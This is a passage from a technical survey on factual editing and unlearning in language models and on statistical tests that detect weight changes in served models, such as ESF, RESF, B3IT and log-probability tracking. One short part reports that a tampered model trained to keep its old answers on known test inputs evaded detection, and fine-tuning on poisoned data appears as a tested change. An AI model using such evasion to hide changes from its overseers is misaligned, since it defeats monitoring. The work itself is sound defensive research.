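Han and colleagues use a similar formula and estimate the counterpart of $C$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They replace the strict constraint with a penalty. For a single key, this makes the weight change smaller but does not change its direction.

Like any rank-one change, $\Delta$ shifts every input along the same vector, by an amount that depends on one dot product. For an input with key $k$, the output of the MLP shifts by

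$$\Delta k = m(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad m(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The number $m(k)$ is the match between the input's key and the covariance-adjusted key $C^{-1}k_*$. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that the edit doesn't affect.

The adjustment reduces the influence of whatever most texts have in common. Suppose each key has only two numbers, the first typically about 4 in size and the second about 1, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 16 and 1. Let $k_*$ be (4, 1).

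| Key | Plain dot product with $k_*$, as a share of $k_* \cdot k_*$ | Match |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 100% | 1 |
| (4, 0) | 94% | 0.5 |
| (4, −1) | 88% | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 6% | 0.5 |
| (1, 4) | 47% | 2.1 |

The key (4, −1) is similar to the edited key, but the edit doesn't change its output. The key (1, 4) has the same length as $k_*$, yet the edit shifts its output more than twice as far as it shifts the output for the edited prompt. Ordinary text rarely produces such a key, because the second number is four times its typical size, but a search that maximised the match would still move towards it.

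The match is tiny for most text. Its mean square over ordinary keys is $1/q$, where $q = k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. For keys with $n$ entries, $q$ averages $n$, so when $n$ is 10,000, a typical subject's match with unrelated text is about 0.01.

Other facts about the same subject are far more exposed to the edit. A language model computes the key at a token from that token and the ones before it, so "The Eiffel Tower was completed in" produces the same key at "Tower" as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The edit therefore shifts the representation at "Tower" by the same amount in both prompts, and only later layers can keep the change of city from affecting the date. Prompts like these are the most promising place to look for side effects.

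### Three unlearning methods

Unlearning usually starts from a *forget set* of unwanted texts and a *retain set* of texts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Training then minimises a forget loss plus a multiple of a retain loss. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the retain loss is normally the ordinary training loss, and that methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

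*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, treats the forget texts as examples of answers that the model should avoid. If $\rho$ is the probability that the current model gives a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, the loss simplifies to

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\rho^\beta\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating shows that each training step lowers the text's log-probability with a strength of $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. The strength is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, it has fallen to about 0.09 by the time the text has become $e^{30}$ times less probable. Plain gradient ascent on the training loss keeps a strength of 1 throughout, and Jia and colleagues credit NPO with being more stable for avoiding the collapse that can follow.

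The first-order rule indicates which other inputs NPO affects. A training step of size $\eta$ on a forget text $t$ changes the log-probability of answer $y$ to input $x$ by roughly

$$-\,\eta\,\frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta}\;\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p(t)$$

Unlearning therefore most affects answers whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the forget texts. These answers may share a topic with the forget set, or only a format such as multiple choice. The forget loss also doesn't specify which text should replace the forgotten one, so it does little to limit side effects.

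*RMU*, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, steers representations instead of answers. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, give its forget loss as

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \lVert r_\theta(x) - c\,v\rVert^2$$

Here $r_\theta(x)$ is the representation of a forget text at an intermediate layer, $v$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ sets its length. The loss pulls the representations of all forget texts towards the same point, so texts on unrelated subjects should become nearly identical at that layer. For example, two representations at (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0. If training moves them to (4.2, 3.9) and (3.9, 4.2), near a target of (4, 4), their similarity rises to 0.997. Pairs of forget texts that were dissimilar before training are therefore well suited to detecting RMU through similarity judgements.

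Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, compute the weight change directly, with no training at all. GROM collects keys from forget tokens and retain tokens as the columns of two matrices, $X_f$ and $X_r$. A third matrix, $D$, specifies how far and in which direction the output for each forget key should move. The weight change is

$$P = \frac{w_f}{s}\,D X_f^\top A^{-1}, \qquad A = \frac{w_r}{r}X_rX_r^\top + \frac{w_f}{s}X_fX_f^\top + \mu I$$

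Here $s$ and $r$ are the numbers of forget and retain keys, $w_f$ and $w_r$ weight forgetting and retaining, and $\mu$ sets the penalty on large changes. The inverse of $A$ serves the same purpose as $C^{-1}$ in ROME.

GROM has two versions of $D$. For memorised text, each column pushes against the token the model should no longer produce, and a factor between 0 and 1 weakens this push for common words. A token that makes up 0.1% of the forget tokens and 0.02% of the retain tokens gets a factor of 1 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.8, while a token that is equally frequent in both gets 0. If "wand" is far more frequent in a forgotten novel than in the retained text, a sentence about a conjuror in which "wand" is the right next word would be a good test of side effects.

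For multiple-choice questions, every column of $D$ is the same random vector $cu$. The formula then reduces to

$$P = c\,w_f\;u\,(A^{-1}\bar x_f)^\top$$

where $\bar x_f$ is the average forget key. This is a rank-one change of the same form as a ROME edit, with the average forget key in place of the key for the Eiffel Tower. Inputs respond in proportion to their match with that average, whether or not they have anything to do with the forgotten subject.

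### One edit and four groups of inputs

Suppose the Eiffel Tower edit raises the logit of "Rome" by 12 relative to the logit of "Paris" when the match is 1, and by proportionally less when the match is lower. In a real model, later layers would distort this proportion. The table shows one invented prompt from each group.

| Group | Prompt | Match | "Rome" minus "Paris" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
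| Edited prompt | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | 1 | −8 | 4 |
| Paraphrase | To see the Eiffel Tower, fly to | 0.9 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Related subject | The Louvre is in the city of | 0.3 | −7 | −3.4 |
| Unrelated text | The city I would most like to visit is | 0.02 | −0.1 | 0.14 |

On the edited prompt, "Rome" should overtake "Paris" and the other tokens should keep their relative probabilities. To check this, the tester can remove both cities from the two models' distributions, rescale the rest of each to sum to one, and compute the total variation distance between them. The right change in similarity is harder to define. The tower should move closer to the Colosseum as a place to visit on the same day, but as a building it should still resemble Blackpool Tower more. A triplet of those three, described only as buildings, would reveal an unwanted change if the Colosseum became the closer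 match. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, note that it is difficult to say in general what else should follow from a counterfactual edit.

Every paraphrase should also produce "Rome". The number to report is the smallest lead "Rome" has on any paraphrase, because an average can hide a wording that still gives "Paris". Two paraphrases should stay as similar to each other as they were before the edit. If their cosine similarity drops, the edit has probably affected one wording more than the other. Han and colleagues describe this kind of inconsistency when an editor changes several facts about one entity separately, since the changes can point in conflicting directions. Luo and colleagues also include reversed and multi-step questions among those whose answers should change. For this edit, examples might be "Which famous iron tower is in Rome?"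 and "What language do people speak around the Eiffel Tower?"

The Louvre's location hasn't changed, so the model's answer about it and its neighbours should stay the same. In the example, "Paris" remains the top answer, so a test that checks only top answers would pass. But if "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates, the probability of "Rome" rises from 0.09% to 3.2%, a total variation distance of 0.031. For similarity, the tester can check triplets that leave out the tower, such as whether the Louvre is still closer to Notre-Dame than to the Colosseum.

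Unrelated text should not change in either respect. Here the edit moves the logit gap for the travel prompt by 0.24, but the top answer flips and total variation is 0.060, twice that for the Louvre. A search that maximised flips or total variation would therefore choose the travel prompt, even though the edit moved the Louvre's gap 15 times as far. Measuring the shift in the logit gap avoids this problem. For similarity, the tester can fix a set of reference texts and sum the squared changes in an input's cosine similarities with them. The tester still needs to know how large that sum would be after some other weight change of the same size.

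### Measurements on edited models

Nishi and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of how an edit distorts similarity. They trained a two-layer model from scratch on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three circular orders. The model learned facts such as which entity comes two places clockwise of another, and its representations formed rings that matched the orders. After editing a fact with ROME, they measured the distortion as

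$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{edited}} - D_{\text{original}}\rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{original}}\rVert_F}$$

where each $D$ is a table of the distances between all pairs of entities. All the inputs were ordinary sequences of entities and relations.

The experiment used 25 false edits for each of four distances, moving the answer one to four places round the circle. Average distortion was about 12 times as high for two-place edits as for one-place edits, and about 15 times as high for four-place edits. Recall of facts in a circle that the editing method was supposed to preserve fell by 2 percentage points after a one-place edit and by 67 points after a two-place edit. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across these correcting edits, distortion explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

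These losses are far larger than one would expect from a single edit to a full-size model, because one matrix is a large part of a two-layer network. Nishi and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B with 36 false edits about the order of the months, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that handles many facts at once. The ring formed by the months became more distorted as the false answers moved further from the true ones, and accuracy on general exam questions gradually fell. Editing therefore damaged the larger model too, but with 36 edits rather than one. The distance measure is also sensitive to changes in scale that don't affect similarity. Doubling the length of every representation gives $R = 1$ but changes no cosine or nearest neighbour.

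*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested whether someone who has only the edited model can tell which facts an editor changed. The experiments used two older language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each edited with four methods. ROME and MEMIT calculate the weight change with formulas, while MEND and MALMEN train a second network to compute it. The inputs were both ordinary paraphrases of the edited prompts and prompts about unedited facts. A simple classifier was trained on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, using the last layer's representation of each prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities.

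The table gives the range of F1 scores across two models and two datasets. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that had been edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. Guessing gives an F1 of about 50.

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98 |
| MEMIT | 74–89 |
| MALMEN | 62–76 |
| MEND | 54–81 |
| No edit | 46–50 |

ROME stands out because it makes the model unusually confident about the new fact. For MALMEN, representations alone gave scores of only 49 to 63, so similarity judgements based on the last layer would be weak evidence of such an edit. When the classifier was trained on MALMEN edits in one dataset and tested on those in the other, it scored 62 on GPT-2 XL in one direction and 7 in the other.

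The experiment included only edits that had worked on a paraphrase, which makes detection easier. It also tested only facts that the editor meant to change. A suspiciously confident answer can lead a searcher to the edited fact, but it doesn't reveal whether the edit also changed other facts, such as those about the Louvre.

### Measurements on unlearned models

Chen and colleagues looked for changes in a model's responses to prompts far from the unlearned material. They used RMU and NPO to make four language models, with 7 to 34 billion weights, unlearn WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They then used a classifier to predict from a single response whether it came from the original or the unlearned model. The test prompts were ordinary questions from WMDP, general exam questions from MMLU, and everyday chat requests. The table shows the classifier's accuracy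 for RMU using only the response text, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Forgotten subjects | General exam | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 77% | 65% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% |

Unlearning could be detected from the text of Zephyr-7B, the smallest model, 91% of the time on the forgotten subjects but only 54% of the time on the general exam. When the same model was unlearned with NPO, the detection rate was at least 99% on every test set. Chen and colleagues attribute this to NPO degrading responses even to unrelated prompts.

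Classifiers given the representations just before the logits did much better on RMU, with 98% to almost 100% accuracy on a mixture of forgotten and general questions. The clearest shifts were at the intermediate layers that RMU changes, such as layer 7 in Zephyr and Llama. The last layer showed no visible shift along the main direction of variation, so the classifier must have relied on a subtler pattern. A tester with white-box access should therefore also compare representations at intermediate layers.

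These classifiers distinguish an unlearned model from its original, which is easier than distinguishing unlearning from other fine-tuning. There is some evidence that the pattern is partly shared across models. Classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi recognised RMU in the other models with 75% to 99% accuracy, but the one trained on Llama did little better than guessing on the other models.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured representations with Fisher information and CKA, which scores similarity across whole sets of inputs. In one set of tests, they applied unlearning to Yi-6B to remove scientific abstracts and computer code. The inputs were ordinary texts from the forget set, the retain set and unrelated sources. After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate cut accuracy from 78.9% to 65.4% on the forget set and from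 65.5% to 54.0% on the retain set. Yet CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer, and the Fisher information changed only slightly.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the representations remained largely intact. The CKA scores can't support a conclusion that strong, because a score near 1 is possible even when many near-ties flip or the representations of a few texts change severely.

After 100 requests, the internal measures distinguished cases whose outputs looked similar. Xu and colleagues summarised the drift as a "PCA distance", the distance the centre of the representations moves in the plane of their two main directions of variation, averaged over layers.

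| Learning rate | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Distance, forget texts | Distance, retain texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 14.4% | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 6.2% | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | below 0.1% | 0.0% | 133.2 | 121.5 |

Accuracy collapsed in all three runs, but the representations moved more than ten times as far at the highest rate as at the other two. CKA also stayed low at that rate but was much higher at the others. In every run, the representations of the retain texts moved nearly as far as those of the forget texts, so any ordinary text would have exposed the change. A more selective method, which combined gradient ascent with the weight selection from WAGLE, moved the forget texts' representations by 26.0 and the retain texts' by 8.4, but still cut accuracy on the retain set by 14 points.

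The Fisher information in this study is the average squared gradient over a set of texts, computed once for the original model and once for the unlearned one. It measures how strongly each model would respond to a further small weight change, not how far unlearning moved the outputs. The values shifted downwards after the most aggressive unlearning, so sensitive inputs built for the original model may be less useful for monitoring the unlearned one.

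Suppressed knowledge can sometimes be recovered, so a wrong answer after unlearning doesn't show that the information has gone.

The GROM experiments also used ordinary inputs. On Llama-3-8B, a single GROM edit lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 73% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 65% to 55%, so at least one general question in ten went from a right answer to a wrong one. Batorski and colleagues report that GROM still preserved MMLU accuracy best among the seven methods they compared. In a separate test with fifty facts on a smaller Llama model, the score on facts that GROM should have preserved went from 28.1 to 28.0, though gains and losses on individual answers may have cancelled out.

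None of these studies optimised an input to reveal the edit or the unlearning. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, where MiSentry's optimised images detected unlearning in most tests. In the language model studies, ordinary text could expose large changes. The studies don't establish how much more a constructed text would reveal, which matters most for small edits that ordinary text misses.

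### Collateral damage or a successful search

Suppose a search finds a fluent question about museum opening hours that the edited model answers differently from the original. However hard the question was to find, the change can reasonably be called collateral damage, because the editor wanted to change one fact, the original answer was right, and a customer who asks the question will now get a wrong one.

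The objection is that this search would have found something for any weight change. There are so many fluent texts that some are bound to be near-tied, and any weight change breaks some of those ties. The travel prompt flipped with a match of only 0.02, so rounding the weights to fewer bits might have flipped it too. On this view, the question about opening hours reveals a weak spot in the original model and very little about the Eiffel Tower edit.

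Both sides can be right about the same input. Running the model before and after the edit shows whether the answer got worse, but blaming the edit itself requires knowing how much another weight change of the same size would have changed the answer. The objection matters a great deal to an engineer judging the quality of an edit, but not to someone who only wants to detect that the weights have changed, because they need an input that responds to any change.

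### The equal-norm control

A random weight change of the same size can supply the comparison. For each matrix that the edit changed, draw a matrix $G$ of the same shape with independent Gaussian entries and rescale it:

$$\Delta_{\text{random}} = \lVert\Delta\rVert_F\,\frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert_F}$$

Adding $\Delta_{\text{random}}$ to the original weights gives a control model. The engineer repeats the whole search with the control model in place of the edited one, using the same starting texts, number of steps and fluency limit. With 19 control models, an edit that behaved like random noise would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest gap. An unedited model, which *Has this Fact been Edited?* used as its baseline, can't replace these controls because its weights haven't changed.

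The comparison should use both the number of flips and the size of the shift in the logit gap. In the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, evenly spread noise typically shifted the output by 0.08, while a rank-one change of the same norm could shift it by 5. Searching for the most responsive layer vector of the same length can raise the shift from noise only to about 0.16. The objection is right about flips, since a shift of 0.08 is enough to break a near-tie, but wrong about large shifts in the edited layer.

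This also means that a search will nearly always find a larger shift from a rank-one edit than from Gaussian noise of equal norm, because the edit puts its whole norm into one direction. On ordinary text, the noise can cause the larger shift, because $C^{-1}$ turns the edit away from common directions. In the example with two-number keys, the typical shift from equal-norm noise is about twice that from the edit. An engineer would therefore judge the edit cleaner than noise from ordinary inputs alone, but less clean from search results alone.

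Two further controls, both with the same norm as the edit, help to explain a large shift.

| Control | What a larger shift under the real edit would show |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | The edit does more than evenly spread noise of the same size |
| Random rank-one change | Its direction matters, not just its concentration |
| Real edit of another subject, rescaled | The effect is specific to this subject |

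Suppose we search prompts that don't mention the tower for the largest shift in the gap between "Rome" and "Paris", and find 0.4 with Gaussian noise, 0.9 with random rank-one changes and 1.5 with rescaled edits of other subjects. A shift of 3.6 on the Louvre prompt then counts as damage from the Eiffel Tower edit, but the travel prompt's shift of 0.24 does not, even though its answer flipped. If the other edits had also produced shifts of about 3.6, the editing method would be at fault rather than this particular edit.

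Adding noise to the weights is a weak control for unlearning by training, because training concentrates its changes in directions that depend on the training texts. A better control is to fine-tune the original model on harmless text until its weights have moved as far as they did during unlearning. Testing Chen and colleagues' classifiers on models fine-tuned this way would show whether the classifiers recognise unlearning or any fine-tuning of that size.

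## Telling a weight change from noise

A near-tied input is useful because a tiny disturbance can change the model's answer to it, but the disturbance can come from something other than the weights. Before attributing a new answer to a weight change, a tester has to know how much the answers vary when the weights stay the same.

### Why answers vary when the weights don't

The most familiar cause is sampling. At temperatures above zero, a language model draws its tokens at random, and the operator can change how it draws them. In the toy model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the probability of "Paris" from 84% to 98%, and a weight change that made the model more confident could have the same effect. Operators can also restrict the draw to the $k$ most probable tokens (*top-k*) or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (*top-p*).

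Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling, but some variation remains because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. On a server, the order can depend on how many requests share a batch, so the logits for a prompt depend slightly on how busy the service is. They also depend on the type of GPU and the software version, and a provider may send two successive requests to different machines.

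Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues observed this variation in GPT-4.1 (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). For two weeks they sent it the prompt "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the first output token. The values fluctuated around steady averages.

Repeating a query averages out fluctuations of this kind, but not the effect of a new system prompt or a lasting move to different hardware. Either change shifts every answer in the same way until the provider reverses it.

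### The null hypothesis and two kinds of error

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the weights have not changed since the tester recorded the reference answers. A *false alarm* means reporting a change when there was none, and a *miss* means failing to report a real one. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A tester who reports a change whenever the p-value is below 5% has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

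A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A year has 8,760 hours, so hourly tests would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. Reducing the expected number to one a year requires a rate of about 0.01%.

Tests on a model's answers check whether the old and new ones come from the same distribution, so they test the null hypothesis about the weights only indirectly. If the provider changes its GPUs, the distribution can change while the weights do not, and even a perfectly calibrated test will raise a false alarm about the weights.

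### ESF's list of permitted tokens

Bai and colleagues' method, ESF, reports tampering when an answer contains a token outside a recorded list. In their experiments, the list held the 50 most probable first tokens for each input, and the tester sent each input once.

A model that samples only from its top 50 tokens can't produce any other token unless something has changed. This is why Bai and colleagues found no false alarms under three sampling settings that stayed within that limit. The false alarms mentioned earlier appeared only when the unmodified model could choose from its top 100 tokens.

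With a single input, detection ranged from 43.4% to 100% across five language models and eight kinds of change. With five inputs, it was at least 99.2% in every case. The lowest rates were for 8-bit quantisation. A 43.4% detection rate from one query means that quantisation moved, on average, 43.4% of the sampled answers outside the original top 50. These inputs were very different from ordinary text, which would rarely show so large an effect. A version that kept the inputs close to natural text detected 27.6% of changes with one input and 93.4% with five.

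Rounding differences may also change outputs this fragile. If the 50th and 51st tokens have almost equal logits, a different GPU could swap their order. The four settings in the false-alarm test varied only top-k and top-p, so the zero rates don't measure the effect of hardware. An owner could guard against this by recording the list on several machines and permitting every token that appears on any of them.

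The inputs must also remain secret. When Bai and colleagues trained a tampered model to keep its old answers on half of the inputs, the detection rate using one of those inputs fell to zero. The rate using the other half remained relatively high.

### RESF and changes of temperature

RESF, the method of Hu and colleagues, also looks for unlisted tokens but allows for the occasional harmless one. Let $p_{\text{out}}$ be the total probability that the original model gives to all unlisted tokens. An unlisted token counts as tampering only if it appears within the first $N_E$ answers, where

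$$N_E = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\alpha_E)}{\log(1-p_{\text{out}})} \right\rceil$$

and $\alpha_E$ is the false-alarm rate that the owner will accept from this check. With $\alpha_E = 1\%$ and $p_{\text{out}} = 0.1\%$, the check covers the first 11 answers. The chance of a false alarm in that window is 1.09%.

The small excess over 1% comes from rounding up, and it can be much larger. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 5%, the formula gives $N_E = 1$, so the check raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Hu and colleagues list only tokens with a probability above 1%, so several rarer tokens could easily add up to 5%. Rounding down would keep the false-alarm rate within 1%, but it would switch the check off whenever $p_{\text{out}}$ exceeds 1%.

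A second check looks at how often each listed token appears. If the owner recorded probabilities $p_i$ at temperature $T_0$ and the provider now uses $T$, the new probabilities are

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{T_0}{T}$$

The tester finds the $\beta$ that best fits the observed answers, then measures the remaining mismatch with Pearson's statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(n_i - e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

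Here $n_i$ is the number of times token $i$ appeared and $e_i$ the number expected at the fitted temperature.

Suppose the owner recorded three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 0.7. Halving the temperature gives $\beta = 2$ and probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2%. If 100 answers split 78, 20 and 2, the statistic is close to zero and the test attributes the difference to temperature. If they split 60, 10 and 30, no temperature fits, because changing the temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. The search for $\beta$ starts at 1, which gives the best fit and a statistic of 53.

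The alarm threshold in this example is about 14.5. It is higher than it would be for a single test because RESF repeats the check after every answer from the 30th to the 100th, so Hu and colleagues divide the check's 5% false-alarm limit by 71.

ESF and RESF were tested on the same families of models, but with different altered copies. The table shows the range of detection rates across five models.

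| Change | ESF, 1 input | ESF, 5 inputs | RESF, 1 input | RESF, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 72–100% | 100% | 75–88% | at least 99.99% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56–80% | at least 99.8% | 32–64% | at least 97.8% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 43–66% | at least 99.2% | 38–82% | at least 97.0% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 56–81% | at least 99.6% | 62–86% | at least 99.99% |

RESF needs many more queries than ESF for similar results. It may send each input 100 times, while ESF sends it once. RESF's advantage is that it also uses changes among the listed tokens, which ESF ignores.

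RESF's headline detection rate, 98.80%, comes from using five inputs to test for a small change, ten steps of fine-tuning on poisoned data. A single input detected that change 37.65% of the time. If one alarm were enough, five independent inputs with that rate would detect it about 91% of the time, and adding inputs could only raise the false-alarm rate. But the false-alarm rate on the same model fell from 1.52% with one input to 0.54% with five. Hu and colleagues describe their test for a single input, so the figures for five either come from another way of combining inputs or contain an error.

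Pooling the evidence can lower both error rates. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) combine tests of several text features, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, using *Fisher's method*, which adds up $-2\log P$ over independent p-values and compares the total with what chance would produce. Five inputs with p-values of 10% each would not raise an alarm individually at the 5% level, but their combined p-value is 1.1%. Dima and colleagues also use the simpler *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so at least one of the five p-values would have to fall below 1%.

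### B3IT's comparison at near-ties

ESF and RESF need the original weights to build their inputs, but *Black-Box Border Input Tracking* (B3IT) needs only queries. Chauvin and colleagues based it on their finding that exact ties become extremely sensitive at low temperature.

The tester finds near-ties by sending each short prompt three times at temperature zero. Three is the cheapest number of repeats unless more than three quarters of the prompts are near-tied. The tester then selects five prompts and records 50 answers to each. In every later test, the tester requests three new one-token answers to each of these prompts, 15 in all.

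In its simplest form, B3IT reports a change if the old and new answers contain different sets of tokens. This works well when a weight change breaks a tie. If the old answers include both "Yes" and "No" and the changed model always answers "Yes", B3IT always reports a change because "No" is missing.

An unchanged model often triggers the alarm too, because its answers to a near-tied prompt can all agree by chance. Three answers to an even two-way tie agree 25% of the time, so with five such prompts the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%. Answers to uneven near-ties agree more often, and with a 90 to 10 split, three answers agree 73% of the time. Asking for eight answers per prompt would reduce the false-alarm rate for five even ties to 3.8%, but would take 40 queries instead of 15.

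In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues average total variation over the prompts, which prevents a single prompt with three identical answers from deciding the result. When two answers are equally likely, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 1/6. The table shows what five such prompts would produce on an unchanged model.

| Prompts with three identical answers | Average distance | Probability |
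|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 23.7% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 39.6% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 26.4% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.1% |

With a threshold of 0.4, the test would raise a false alarm 1.6% of the time. It would always detect a change that broke at least four of the five ties. If a change broke exactly three, the test would detect it 44% of the time.

Real near-ties are rarely this even, so the threshold has to be estimated from the model's own answers. A tester can repeatedly draw three answers per prompt from a large recorded set, compute the average distance each time, and choose a threshold that few of these averages exceed. The recorded answers should come from different times of day to include the variation caused by batches and hardware.

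### B3IT on altered models and live services

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on *TinyChange*, a benchmark that alters copies of a model by fine-tuning (full or LoRA), pruning, or adding Gaussian noise to the weights, each at graded strengths. They used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. Fine-tuning ranged from one step to 4,096, and pruning removed from about a millionth of the weights to all of them. They mixed their queries with simulated traffic so that the unaltered models would show realistic numerical noise.

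They summarise accuracy as the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a test of a changed model scores higher than a test of an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

B3IT reached an average AUC of 0.9, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The closest competing method that also uses only output tokens reached 0.88 for $67. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the model had been fine-tuned for a single step. Sampling ten answers to each of five prompts gave better results than sampling 50 answers to one prompt.

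An average AUC depends on the mix of changes in the benchmark. If a test separated 80% of the altered models perfectly and did no better than guessing on the rest, its average would also be 0.9. TinyChange contains no quantisation, factual edits or unlearning, so the figure is weak evidence of how well B3IT detects them. A test with an AUC of 0.9 can also perform poorly at the very low false-alarm rates needed for hourly monitoring.

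Chauvin and colleagues looked for near-ties at 131 live endpoints covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one near-tie at 78% of the endpoints and at least five at 69%. These figures include services that reason before answering, for which they compared the first word of the reasoning. The method could not work on two endpoints whose reasoning was hidden. They left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excluded many of the most capable models.

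For continuous monitoring, they took the 53 endpoints with near-ties from an earlier list of 93 and tested each one daily for 23 days. They counted a change as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints changed in this way.

One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts open models. The company wrote that on January 29 it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other providers. They may be related to a similar redirection that Together AI announced on January 23, but this is a guess. The remaining five changes have no such explanation.

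The four-day condition makes chance alarms very unlikely, but it also makes the test much less sensitive than the one on TinyChange. When an even two-way tie collapses to one of its tokens, the distance is 0.5, which doesn't exceed the threshold. Exceeding it takes a new token, a tie among more tokens, or the collapse of an uneven tie to its less common token. The test is therefore suited to detecting replaced models, but it could miss slight fine-tuning or any change that the provider reversed within four days.

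### Log probabilities and whole answers

Near-ties are unnecessary when a service returns log probabilities. *Log-probability tracking* sends the same short prompt ten times, records the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens, and averages the values for each token. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages.

A tester can set the threshold with a *permutation test*. Suppose ten old and ten new answers differ by 0.04 on average. The tester shuffles the 20 answers into two groups of ten, recomputes the difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference of at least 0.04. The test assumes that the answers are interchangeable when nothing has changed, but it doesn't require the noise to have a particular distribution.

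Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), by contrast, compare complete answers in *Model Equality Testing*. They asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, collected about ten 50-token continuations of each, and counted the positions at which two continuations of the same passage have the same token. If pairs from the reference agree at 30 positions on average, pairs from the service at 32, and pairs with one from each at 27, the distance between the reference and the service is 30 + 32 − 2 × 27 = 8. The expected distance between two identical distributions is zero.

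At the 5% level, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantised models and models with *watermarks*, hidden statistical patterns in their output. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models as differing from the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had used those weights, a 5% test would have flagged one or two on average.

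The next table combines two studies that used TinyChange. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices. The studies used different sets of models and changes, so small differences between the two studies' results mean little.

| Models in study | Method | Average AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Five | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
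| Five | Model Equality Testing, $T = 1$ | 0.670 | $146 |
| Nine | B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Nine | Model Equality Testing, $T = 0$ | 0.88 | $67 |

Log-probability tracking's low cost is better supported than its accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 0.864 to 0.958, which overlaps with the algebra questions' interval of 0.802 to 0.944. The method's main limitation is access, since only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

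Model Equality Testing costs more, but a customer can run it on prompts from their own work to learn whether the answers they receive have changed. *AgentProv* (2026) extends this kind of test to AI agents by comparing how often a service chooses each available tool.

In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 live endpoints hourly for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. B3IT detected eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The two methods give roughly similar rates, although neither study had a complete record of real changes to check against.

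### What an alarm leaves open

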